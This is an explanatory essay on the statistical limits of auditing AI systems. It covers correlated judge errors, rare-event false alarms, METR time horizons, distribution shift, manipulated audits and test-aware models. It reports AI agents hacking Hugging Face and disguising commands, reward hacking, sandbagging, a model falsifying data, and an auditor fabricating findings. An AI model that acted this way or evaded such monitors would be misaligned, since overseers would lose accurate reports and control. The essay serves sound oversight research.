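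The limit assumes that judging an output is about as hard as producing it. Judging is often easier, most obviously when a computer can check a proof. Judges have also improved a great deal since these experiments. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI systems find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. By July 2026 the best models found 99% of the errors, up from about 30% eighteen months earlier. The 99% comes from the part of the benchmark with single errors, and the paper used a different model to measure how many reported errors were real. Even so, if a judge can find errors this well in papers that it could not have written better itself, it can save far more than half the labels.

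### Errors that judges share with the model

So far the examples have assumed that the judge and the model never make the same mistake. When they do, the judge approves a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. The next table again uses two-option questions, with the model and the judge each wrong on 10% of them, but varies the overlap:

| Share of the model's failures that the judge also gets wrong | Outputs flagged | ρ² | What each label is worth |
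|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.44 | 1.80 |
| A tenth (independent errors) | 18% | 0.39 | 1.64 |
| Half | 10% | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| All | 0% | none | 1.00 |

When half the failures overlap, the judge flags 10% of outputs, which happens to equal the true failure rate. The judge therefore looks accurate on average, but half of its flags are false and it misses half of the failures. When all the failures overlap, the judge approves every output.

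*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measures how similar models are by how much their mistakes overlap, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracy alone. It finds that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, a new judge may save fewer human labels than its accuracy suggests.

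Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If they are all wrong on the same cases, the vote is still wrong on 10%. The auditor can't assume the errors are independent, just as engineers can't assume it for redundant aircraft software.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same concern about AI systems that do safety research. It argues that their outputs may be more correlated than those of human researchers because the systems share weights, data and training methods, and that training pressure will concentrate their remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, the human labels that auditors use to correct a judge could miss the same mistakes as the judge, and prediction-powered inference would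 not remove the resulting bias. These are predictions, not measurements.

### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

Auditors also use AI to search long records of what AI agents did. METR relied on it to investigate the Hugging Face incident, a 2026 hack by AI agents. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long, and that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. METR warned that one of the reviewing models often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. It also warned that METR's analysis would not have held up if the reviewing models had been deceptive.

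Hall and Thompson tested several such reviewers on transcripts that people had already labeled. The reviewers had to detect reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and sandbagging, in which it hides its abilities. When they wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Researchers had staged most of the sandbagging by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning, so the 80% may not apply to a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

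These rates don't tell an auditor how many of the flags are real, because that also depends on how common misbehaviour is. If a share π of transcripts contains misbehaviour, and the reviewer flags a share t of those and a share f of innocent ones, Bayes' rule gives

share of flags that are real = πt/(πt + (1 − π)f)

For a realistic value of π, Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading monitoring appeared in about 2% of them, as did severe cases of misrepresenting success. The table applies a reviewer with t = 80% and f = 5% to 10,000 transcripts:

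| Share with misbehaviour | Real cases | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

If 2% of the transcripts contain real cases, a human who checks only the flagged ones reads 650 instead of 10,000 and finds 160 of the 200 cases. The other 40 are in transcripts nobody reads. If 0.1% contain real cases, the human reads about 500 transcripts to find eight of the ten.

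Tests of AI reviewers can hide this problem by including far more misbehaviour than real use does. *AutoMonitor-Bench*, by Yang, Hu and colleagues, tested 22 models on 3,010 samples that pair misbehaviour with harmless behaviour, and found that performance varied substantially between models. If half of the samples contain misbehaviour, 94% of the flags from the reviewer in the table would be correct, compared with less than half on the coding sessions.

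Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are not yet suitable for catching every case of misbehaviour but are very useful for estimating how common it is. An auditor can make this estimate by subtracting the expected false alarms from the number of transcripts flagged. This works when misbehaviour is fairly common, but when it is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can distort the estimate. For example, if the auditor assumes a false-alarm rate of 5% when it is really 5.2%, they would estimate a true misbehaviour rate of 2% as about 2.3%, but a true rate of 0.1% as nearly 0.4%, almost four times the correct figure.

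The auditor has to estimate the AI judge's error rates from labeled cases, and with few labels the estimates are unreliable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by estimating the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, while keeping each error rate inside a 75% interval calculated from the labeled cases. This introduces some bias if the true rate lies outside the interval, but it reduces the noise. The average squared error fell by up to 9%, or up to 30% when cases were also grouped by the judge's confidence, which is equivalent to having at most about 10% and 43% more labels. The intervals come from the same labels as the rest of the estimate, so the method makes better use of existing evidence but adds none. An auditor with independent evidence about the judge could set tighter limits.

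Reducing false alarms directly would help more, but training an auditor can make them either less or more frequent. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, or for finding a planted behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming results or to state conclusions it had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared pairs of investigations and some of the models investigated had no hidden behaviour. Without those models, the false-alarm rate did not stay low.

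A reviewer that catches 80% of misbehaviour needs a false-alarm rate of about 1.6% for half of its flags to be correct when misbehaviour occurs in 2% of transcripts. If misbehaviour occurs in 0.1% of transcripts, the rate must be about 0.08%. Showing that the rate is below 0.08% is itself an audit for rare failures. By the rule of three, the reviewer would have to raise no false alarms on about 3,750 transcripts that people have confirmed are free of misbehaviour.

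## Do longer tasks and multi-step agents cost more to audit?

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task that would take a person days. Each label costs more for longer tasks because they take longer to write, run and check, and this already limits how precisely evaluators can measure the best models. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang also argues that the number of labels an auditor needs grows exponentially with the number of steps, but this applies only to a narrow worst case.

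### Wang's composition theorem

Wang treats an agent as a chain of K steps, each of which turns the confidence it receives from the previous step into a new one. Suppose each step has a smoothness constant L of 2. If two inputs to the first step differ by 0.0001, its outputs can differ by up to 0.0002. After ten steps the difference can be about 0.1, or 1,024 times the original. In general, the constants multiply. The calibration gap is accuracy minus confidence, and subtracting the confidence can add at most 1 to the slope, so the constant for the whole chain satisfies

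L_sys ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K + 1

Setting Wang's verification floor equal to the desired precision δ shows that estimating the expected calibration error (ECE) takes about L_sys × ε/δ³ labels, where ε is the error rate. Because this number is proportional to L_sys, Wang concludes that a chain of ten steps with L = 2 needs 1,024 times as many labels as a single-step model, and that a chain of twenty steps needs over a million times as many. This comparison assumes that the single-step model has a constant of 1. The ten-step chain needs about 512 times as many labels as one of its own steps. By Wang's formula, at an error rate of 16%, 14,000 labels would be enough to measure the ECE to within 0.05 for at most three such steps.

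Wang's proof shows only that L_sys is at most the product of the constants plus one, so it doesn't establish the minimum auditing burden that Wang claims. A real chain may be much smoother, and Wang acknowledges that steps with constants below 1 reduce the total.

The worst case requires every step to fold the confidence scale. For example, a step's output might rise from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 0.5, then fall back to 0 as its input goes from 0.5 to 1. Two such steps in a row produce two peaks, and ten produce 512, so an auditor would need extremely narrow bins to follow the pattern. These repeated peaks cannot occur if raising the confidence going into a step never lowers the confidence or accuracy coming out. Under that condition, the chain's accuracy can rise from 0 to 1 only once, and a slope of 1,024 can cover at most about a thousandth of the scale. With B bins that each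 hold the same number of answers, errors cancelling inside bins can hide at most 2/B, the same as for a single step with L = 2, however many steps there are.

A single jump in accuracy affects only the bin that contains it. This also answers Wang's most pessimistic claim, that agents with tools or document retrieval cannot be verified end to end because those steps can change abruptly and so have an infinite constant.

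Wang's evidence for exponential growth is thin. In simulated chains of one to five steps, the number of labels needed rose by a factor of about 1.73 per step, which would compound to a factor of about 240 over ten steps. A simulation can't show whether real agents behave this way. The only real chain had two steps, Llama-3.1-405B followed by Qwen3-Next-80B, on the MMLU questions. Its estimated constant was 3.05, which is 2.16 times the 1.41 for Llama alone. But the 95% interval for Llama runs from 1.13 to 3.02, and the estimate for Qwen alone is 2.45 (interval 1.70 to 4.85), so the chain may be no rougher than Qwen alone.

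### Counting successes from end to end

The theorem applies only to calibration. An auditor who wants to know how often an agent succeeds can ignore the steps and check the outcome. Each run either succeeds or fails, so the standard error is √(ε(1 − ε)/m) for any K. If each of ten steps works 99% of the time and the steps fail independently, the agent fails on 9.6% of tasks, and 1,000 runs measure that rate with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. A one-step system with the same failure rate would need just as many runs to reach the same precision.

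Testing the steps separately doesn't reduce the number of tests. To show that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of tasks, an auditor needs either 299 complete runs without a failure or 299 tests of each of the ten steps without a failure, which is 2,990 tests in all. The second method works only if the steps fail independently and each receives the inputs it would get in real use. Separate tests are more useful for finding which step is at fault.

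### Fewer tasks for the same money

Although the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of steps, the price of each run usually rises with the length of the task. Suppose an auditor has H hours of expert time and labeling takes as long as a person would need to do the task, T hours. The auditor can then label H/T tasks, and the standard error becomes

√(ε(1 − ε)T/H)

The table shows what 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, would buy:

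| Length of task | Tasks labeled | 95% margin at a 50% success rate | Upper limit on the failure rate if every run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,000 | ±2.2 points | 0.15% |
| 8 hours | 250 | ±6.2 points | 1.2% |
| 40 hours | 50 | ±13.9 points | 5.8% |

If tasks lengthen from one hour to forty and the total hours stay fixed, the margin of error becomes √40, or about 6.3, times as wide. Precision falls further for rare failures, because the upper limit on the failure rate rises almost fortyfold. Restoring the original precision on 40-hour tasks would take 80,000 hours.

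Checking a task is often quicker than doing it. If checking took a tenth of the time, the auditor could label ten times as many tasks and every margin of error would be about a third as wide, but the margin for 40-hour tasks would still be 6.3 times the margin for one-hour tasks. Margins stop widening with task length only when checking time stops growing with it, as when a program can test the result, though someone still has to write the long tasks.

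### METR's time horizons

METR has run into this problem with its best-known measurement. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that it pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve. In simplified form, the curve is

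probability of success = 1/(1 + (T/h)ᵇ)

where T is the human time, h is the horizon and b measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and an agent may finish them several times faster than a person.

Repeating a task gives an auditor much less information than writing a new one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded about half the time on the mixed tasks, the correction used for clustered questions implies that six runs of one task give only about as much information as 1.4 different tasks.

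In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the upper end of the 95% interval from 4.4 times the estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. The interval soon widened again because better models needed longer tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, added that estimates of how long people would take are more often guesses for the long tasks.

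In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's estimated time horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR called this "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks" and now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

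Most of the 228 tasks say little about such a model because it nearly always passes them. A task is most informative when the chance of success is close to 50%. If an auditor knows b and has n tasks right at the horizon, the 95% interval extends either side of the estimate by a factor of about

e^(3.9/(b√n))

Suppose success falls from 80% to 50% as tasks become five times longer, which makes b about 0.86. With 31 tasks the factor is 2.3, and with five it is 7.7. METR's interval for Mythos is narrower than that because somewhat shorter tasks also help place the curve. The interval's lower end is above eight hours, which is enough for anyone who only wants to know whether the model's horizon on METR's tasks exceeds a working day.

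Cotra reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. If that trend continued and testing costs were proportional to task length, an auditor who always tested at the horizon on a fixed budget would see the margin of error on the success rate nearly double each year.

Adding more tasks would not remove every error. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of curve matters even more when extrapolating beyond the longest tasks in the suite, none of which took over 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and finds that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes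 to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't change their growth rate. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how long a task any one model can do.

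METR released its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) in November 2026, and its full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations and found none useful. Tasks like this cover work that automatic scoring misses, but a researcher has to spend time scoring each result.

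### Reading what the agents did

An automatic score also doesn't show whether an agent cheated. METR's time-horizon evaluation includes about 1,000 runs per model. Software and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then check those for cheating. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

Investigating a real incident can cost far more. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation of the Hugging Face hack in more detail. Agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their $400,000 of AI analysis works out at about $300 per transcript, although it also covered more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had to raise the investigators'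 usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. (A token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word.)

One person would have needed more than 30 working years to read all 1,300 transcripts, even if each had only a million tokens. At 250 words a minute, a transcript of that length takes about 50 hours to read.

The investigators delegated the reading to AI, but then had to check its work. The AI produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which they struggled to spot-check because short excerpts made little sense without context. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR did not notice for some time. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had disguised some of their own commands in about 7% of them, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot.

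Auditors can answer some questions by reading a random sample of transcripts instead of all of them. METR sampled 30 transcripts to see how many agents had received assignments that originated with one coordinating agent, and found nine, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 49%. Narrowing the margin of error to five percentage points would require reading about 260 transcripts, a fifth of the total.

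A sample of these transcripts can describe this incident, but even reading all 1,300 would not show how often agents behave this way. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that used a shared message board, about 700 joined the attack. That 58% does not estimate how often an agent working alone would join an attack, because the agents recruited and helped one another, and OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used the board. For estimating how often such incidents happen, the 1,300 transcripts are closer to one observation than to 1,300 independent ones.

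## What if the system is used under conditions the audit did not sample?

Every bound so far assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the cases the system will meet in use. If the two distributions differ, a problem called distribution shift, 1,000 tests without a failure still rule out a 0.3% failure rate on cases like the ones tested, but may not rule it out on the cases users bring.

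If conditions in use differ only mildly from those in testing, an auditor can compensate by running more tests. Suppose that no kind of case is more than k times as common in use as in testing, and that the system's failure rate on each kind stays the same. Its overall failure rate in use is then at most k times its rate in testing. If k is 10, an auditor who wants to rule out a 1% failure rate in use must rule out 0.1% in testing, which takes about ten times as many tests without a failure. If k is in the thousands, few auditors could run enough tests.

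### A car tested with little snow

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies large shifts of this kind, in which a condition occurs with probability ε in testing and at least δ in use. (In Wang's paper, ε is the error rate.) In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car's tests included little snow, but its owner drives only in snow.

As an invented example, suppose one test trip in 10,000 is in snow, so ε is 0.0001 and δ is 1. A good car never fails. A bad car fails on 20% of snowy trips and otherwise behaves exactly like the good one. The loss gap is the difference between their failure rates in snow, here 0.2.

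The chance that m random test trips include no snow is (1 − ε)ᵐ. When that happens, both cars produce the same results, but their failure rates for this owner differ by δ × loss gap, or 20 percentage points. The two-point argument then gives Srivastava's bound. In the worse of the two cases, the average error is at least

(δ × loss gap / 4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The 4 could be a 2. Srivastava's proof counts an error only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two rates. Han's version of the argument counts all errors and gives a bound twice as high:

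| Test trips | Snowy trips expected | Chance of no snow | Minimum error (Srivastava) | Minimum error (Han's version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 4.5 points | 9.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After 1,000 trips, an auditor who has to allow for both cars can do little better than report a rate of 10%, although the true rate is either 0% or 20%. The last row is the rule of three, since the auditor needs about 3/ε trips for a 95% chance of at least one in snow.

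The table understates the auditor's difficulty, because the theorem assumes that a single case in the rare condition is enough to identify the system under test. The bad car would fail only one snowy trip in five. If the auditor sees only whether each trip fails, a test trip exposes the bad car with probability 0.2ε, so the auditor needs 150,000 trips instead of 30,000. At 30,000 trips, Srivastava's minimum error would still be 2.7 points.

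### What the bound assumes

In other ways the theorem is pessimistic, because it assumes that the safe and unsafe systems behave identically outside the rare condition. Real faults often have other symptoms. Suppose the bad car also brakes late on 2% of dry trips, compared with 1% for the good car. This is the same problem as telling the two coins apart, so an auditor could reliably distinguish the cars after about 1,550 dry trips, even if it never snowed. But the auditor would have to know that late braking on dry roads goes with failures in snow.

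Srivastava acknowledges this assumption and refers readers to an extension for systems that an audit can partly tell apart. But the extension only allows the two systems to be more alike under the rare condition, and still requires them to be identical outside it. One of its formulas also gives a bound of zero in the case where Srivastava expects it to match the main theorem.

The theorem also gives the auditor no cases from use, and even a few would make a large difference. If the owner drives in snow half the time, five of the owner's own trips have a 97% chance of including snow, slightly better than 30,000 test trips. In general, 3/δ cases from use are as likely to reveal the condition as 3/ε cases from testing. (Srivastava's more favourable result for auditors who can inspect a system's internals does give them cases from use.)

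A new system has no usage records before its release, but a developer can replay tasks that people gave to earlier systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company. OpenAI's monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions in 34 of the new model's runs (0.063%) and 73 of its predecessor's (0.135%). OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers, so the simulation reduces the difference between audit and use but does not remove it.

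### Conditions that nobody can guess

An auditor who thinks of snow can go and test the car in snow, and one deliberate trip then replaces 10,000 random ones. Srivastava's bound for auditors who choose their own tests therefore concerns conditions that they can't guess. A random rule, unknown to the auditor, puts each possible input in the dangerous set with probability ε. Whatever the auditor tries next, the chance of hitting the set is still ε, so m tests find it with probability at most mε. The minimum error is

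(ε × loss gap / 4)(1 − mε)

This bound is much weaker, because it starts with ε instead of δ. With the car's numbers and 1,000 tests, it is 0.00045 percentage points, about 10,000 times smaller than the 4.5 points for random testing. Srivastava points out that a rule that scatters dangerous inputs at random makes them rare for everyone, including the system's users, and that the construction can't make a condition much more common in use than in testing.

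Srivastava uses cryptography to get a large gap. Under standard but unproven assumptions, someone could build a system that misbehaves on every case in use, while no auditor with realistic computing power could find such a case without a secret key. That requires deliberate design. The theorem on random testing assumes the gap, so we need evidence about how people use the system to know whether the theorem applies. Srivastava also says that the bounds describe worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models hide behaviour in this way.

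### When the audited company can react

A company can also make test conditions differ from actual use. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's public ad library. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that came up. The regulators' searches then no longer reflected how common scam ads were on Meta's platforms.

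If a company can tell which questions belong to an audit, it can hide a problem by changing only a few answers. Suppose an auditor checks whether a lending model approves two groups at the same rate, using 200 applicants from each group. Each changed answer moves one group's approval rate by half a point, so hiding a one-point difference takes two changed answers, the example in the paper, and hiding a ten-point difference takes 20. The ten-point case matters more because the measured difference has a standard error of about five points, so the audit could not reliably detect a one-point difference anyway.

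The proposed remedy is to hide the audit questions in a much larger set. The company must answer the whole set, and a cryptographic protocol lets the auditor retrieve some of the answers without revealing which. With 20,000 applicants in each group, the company would have to change 2,000 answers to hide a ten-point difference across the whole set, which gives the auditor many more chances to catch a changed answer.

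A company that has seen the questions can also distort the result without changing any answers, by training many models and submitting the one that does best. Suppose 20 models each have a true error rate of 10% and make independent mistakes. On 1,000 known questions, the best of them would get about 82 wrong, so the auditor would estimate an error rate of about 8.2%. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) notes that retraining the chosen model from the company's own code and data would not expose the selection, because the model did come from that code and data.

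### Does a more flexible model make manipulation easier?

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines whether cleverly chosen questions can protect an auditor. A company first declares what type of model it uses, such as decision trees, and the auditor then asks its questions. Afterwards the company may switch to any other model of the declared type, provided it gives the same answers to those questions, because the auditor could detect a changed answer by asking again. The auditor wants to know how much the approval gap between two groups could change after such a switch.

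Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants and the auditor checks 100 from each. If the declared type is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the company can approve all 900 unchecked applicants in one group and none in the other, or the reverse. Between these extremes, the gap moves by 1.8 on a scale where 2 is the maximum. The theorem gives the range for any audit:

2 − (share of the first group checked + share of the second group checked)

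The formula depends only on how many applicants the auditor checks in each group. Drawing them at random therefore works as well as any other strategy, including choosing each one in light of earlier answers, but only because every strategy does equally badly. Godinot and colleagues title this theorem "No need to aim". To reduce the range to 0.1, the auditor would have to check 95% of both groups. If the company could not switch models, checking the same 100 applicants from each group would measure the gap to within about 14 points.

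The result applies to a certificate that an auditor issues once. An auditor who comes back after the switch with new random questions can measure the new model with the usual standard error, however flexible the model is. This works as long as the company gives the auditor the same answers it gives everyone else.

Real model types can't produce every pattern, so the paper measures how close they come. It calls this measure capacity and defines it by Rademacher complexity, which is based on how well the best model of a given type matches labels assigned by coin toss, on average over many rounds of tosses. Capacity is 0 if the best model does no better than chance and 1 if it always matches every label. At a capacity of 0.2, the best model matches about 60% of the labels on average.

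They calculated capacity for about 500 settings of four kinds of model, from linear classifiers to boosted decision trees, on three datasets about students' exam results, reoffending and income. When the audit covered a tenth of each dataset, the gap could move further as capacity rose on all three. For the most flexible models, the possible movement came close to the maximum on the exam and income data. On the reoffending data, no setting had a capacity above 0.2, and the effect was smaller.

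On the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted new cases best had fairly low capacity and were easy to audit. An honest company would probably choose those. But a company that wanted to evade the audit could choose the setting that was hardest to audit and, in most comparisons, lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions were linear models and single decision trees on the exam data, which had only 395 students.

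The paper also extends the theorem to models that, like many large models, can fit any modest set of labels and still predict well elsewhere. The printed formula doesn't establish this, because it gives zero or less whenever the auditor checks the same share of each group. But a direct calculation supports the conclusion if the models' errors elsewhere are rare enough, because the possible movement is then close to the maximum whichever cases the auditor picks.

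This is a second reason better AI might be harder to audit, but capacity is a poor measure of capability. It describes what a type of model could fit, including noise, not how well a trained model does anything useful. Another example in the paper is a dictionary that stores an answer for each input it has seen and returns zero for everything else. With enough memory, it has the highest possible capacity but can't generalize at all. Capable systems tend to be large, and large models tend to have high capacity. But capacity can't exceed 1, and large models can already fit far more labels than most auditors could check. Once a model has reached that point, a more capable successor doesn't make this problem worse.

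### Models that recognize tests

A model can also behave differently in tests without any help from the company. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. These scores measure how well models can detect tests when asked, not whether they behave differently as a result.

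If a model does act on it, more tests don't remove the resulting bias. The auditor's average squared error has two parts:

(failure rate in use − failure rate in tests)² + variance/m

More labels shrink only the second part. Suppose a model fails on 1% of cases in use, but recognizes 40% of tests and never fails on those. Its failure rate in tests is 0.6%, and the auditor will typically see the following:

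| Labeled tests | Estimate | 95% interval | Contains the true 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.1% to 1.1% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.45% to 0.75% | No |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 0.55% to 0.65% | No |

The larger audits give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in tests, which is not the failure rate in real use. If the model recognized every test, this would be the extreme case of Srivastava's bound, where the rare condition is that the model classifies the case as real. That condition would never occur in testing, so ε would be 0 and the minimum error would be the same for any m. Partial recognition is much less damaging. If a model recognizes 40% of tests, this can lower its measured failure rate by at most 40%. A tenfold reduction would require it to recognize at least 90%.

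The safety organization Apollo Research faced this problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task. Sampling error alone would put the rate between about 0.10% and 0.27%. But in 41% of samples across Apollo's tests at one setting, and 51% at a higher one, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Because of this and because it had only three days to test, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions another case where an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

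The bias can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In simulated security challenges run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded this, the 12% would overstate the danger in real use. The institute says it doesn't yet know whether this was the case.

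It is still uncertain how large the bias usually is. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Auditors can't settle the question just by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, as Li and colleagues point out.

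OpenAI made this kind of check in its simulation of past coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 0.76% in the original work. On the tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, close to the 53% reduction across all tasks. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor on these tasks. It is weaker evidence for the rate of 0.063%, because Astra may have recognized some tests without saying so, and that could have lowered the rate however many tasks OpenAI replayed.

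## How do these limits compare with older impossibility results in statistics?

In Srivastava's snow example, the audit fails because the sample misses a rare but very important condition. Statisticians were already using this argument in 1956. Their theorems help auditors mainly by showing which assumptions make an estimate possible, and some of those assumptions are easy to justify for AI systems.

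### Average harm

An error rate counts every failure equally, but an auditor might want to know the average harm per use, in dollars. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proved that no confidence interval for such an average can be both reliable and informative unless the auditor assumes something about how large the losses can be.

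*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, shows that if a method's 95% intervals for the mean are valid for every distribution with a finite mean, they must include any given number at least 95% of the time. Suppose a system never causes more than $10 of damage per use and averages $1. A second system behaves the same way, except that one use in a million causes $1 billion of damage, which raises its average to $1,001. A sample of 1,000 uses has a 99.9% chance of containing no $1 billion loss, so the two systems nearly always produce the same data. A method whose 95% intervals are valid for both must therefore include $1,001 in at least 94.9% of its intervals for the first system. With a larger and rarer loss, the same argument works for any other figure.

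The usual confidence interval does not reveal this problem. Suppose an AI agent saves its user one minute on 1,999 tasks out of 2,000 and wastes 1,999 minutes on the other one, so that it saves nothing on average. About 61% of audits that sample 1,000 tasks would include only the one-minute savings. Those audits would estimate the average saving at exactly one minute, with a standard error of zero. A much larger sample would reveal this agent's large loss, but for any sample size there is another agent whose loss would be missed in the same way.

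If losses can't be negative, the theorem rules out only upper limits on the average loss. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) notes that an event with probability τ and value v/τ adds v to the average, however small τ is, so a loss too rare to appear in the sample can still make the average large. Lower limits are possible because large losses that do appear are evidence of a high average. If the average loss were $1, each use would have at most a 1% chance of costing $100 or more, so an auditor who sees ten such losses in 100 uses can rule that average out. An auditor can therefore use a sample to show that a system is harmful on average, but would need information beyond the sample to show that it isn't.

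The theorem doesn't apply to error rates because each result is either 0 or 1. By the rule of three, m tests can easily miss an event with a probability of up to about 3/m, but such an event can raise an error rate by no more than that. If the largest possible loss is M dollars, the event can raise the average loss by at most about 3M/m. With 1,000 tests and losses of up to $10 million, this limit is $30,000 per use, which is finite but too large to be useful. If the agent can't spend or destroy more than $100, the limit is 30 cents.

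This also explains why auditors can correct for a mild shift between testing and use. They can weight each failure by the ratio of how common that kind of case is in use to how common it is in testing. If that ratio is never more than k, every score lies between 0 and k. Without such a limit, the scores have no known upper bound, and Bahadur and Savage's impossibility result applies again.

*Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) requires only a weaker assumption, a known limit on a moment such as the variance. If the standard deviation of the losses is at most $1,000, an event with a probability of 3 in 1,000 can add only about $55 to the average. But the auditor can't get that limit from the sample, because a sample that misses the rare loss also understates the standard deviation.

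Guaranteed intervals for bounded scores used to be wide. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists Hoeffding's 1963 bound among several that require more than non-negative values. For 1,000 labels, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points. The ordinary formula gives 1.9 points when the failure rate is 10%, but its 95% coverage is only approximate. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) proves that the Gaffke interval, another method with guaranteed coverage, is asymptotically as narrow as possible. With enough labels, an auditor of bounded scores can therefore get a guaranteed interval with almost no loss of precision.

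### Why absolute values are hard to estimate

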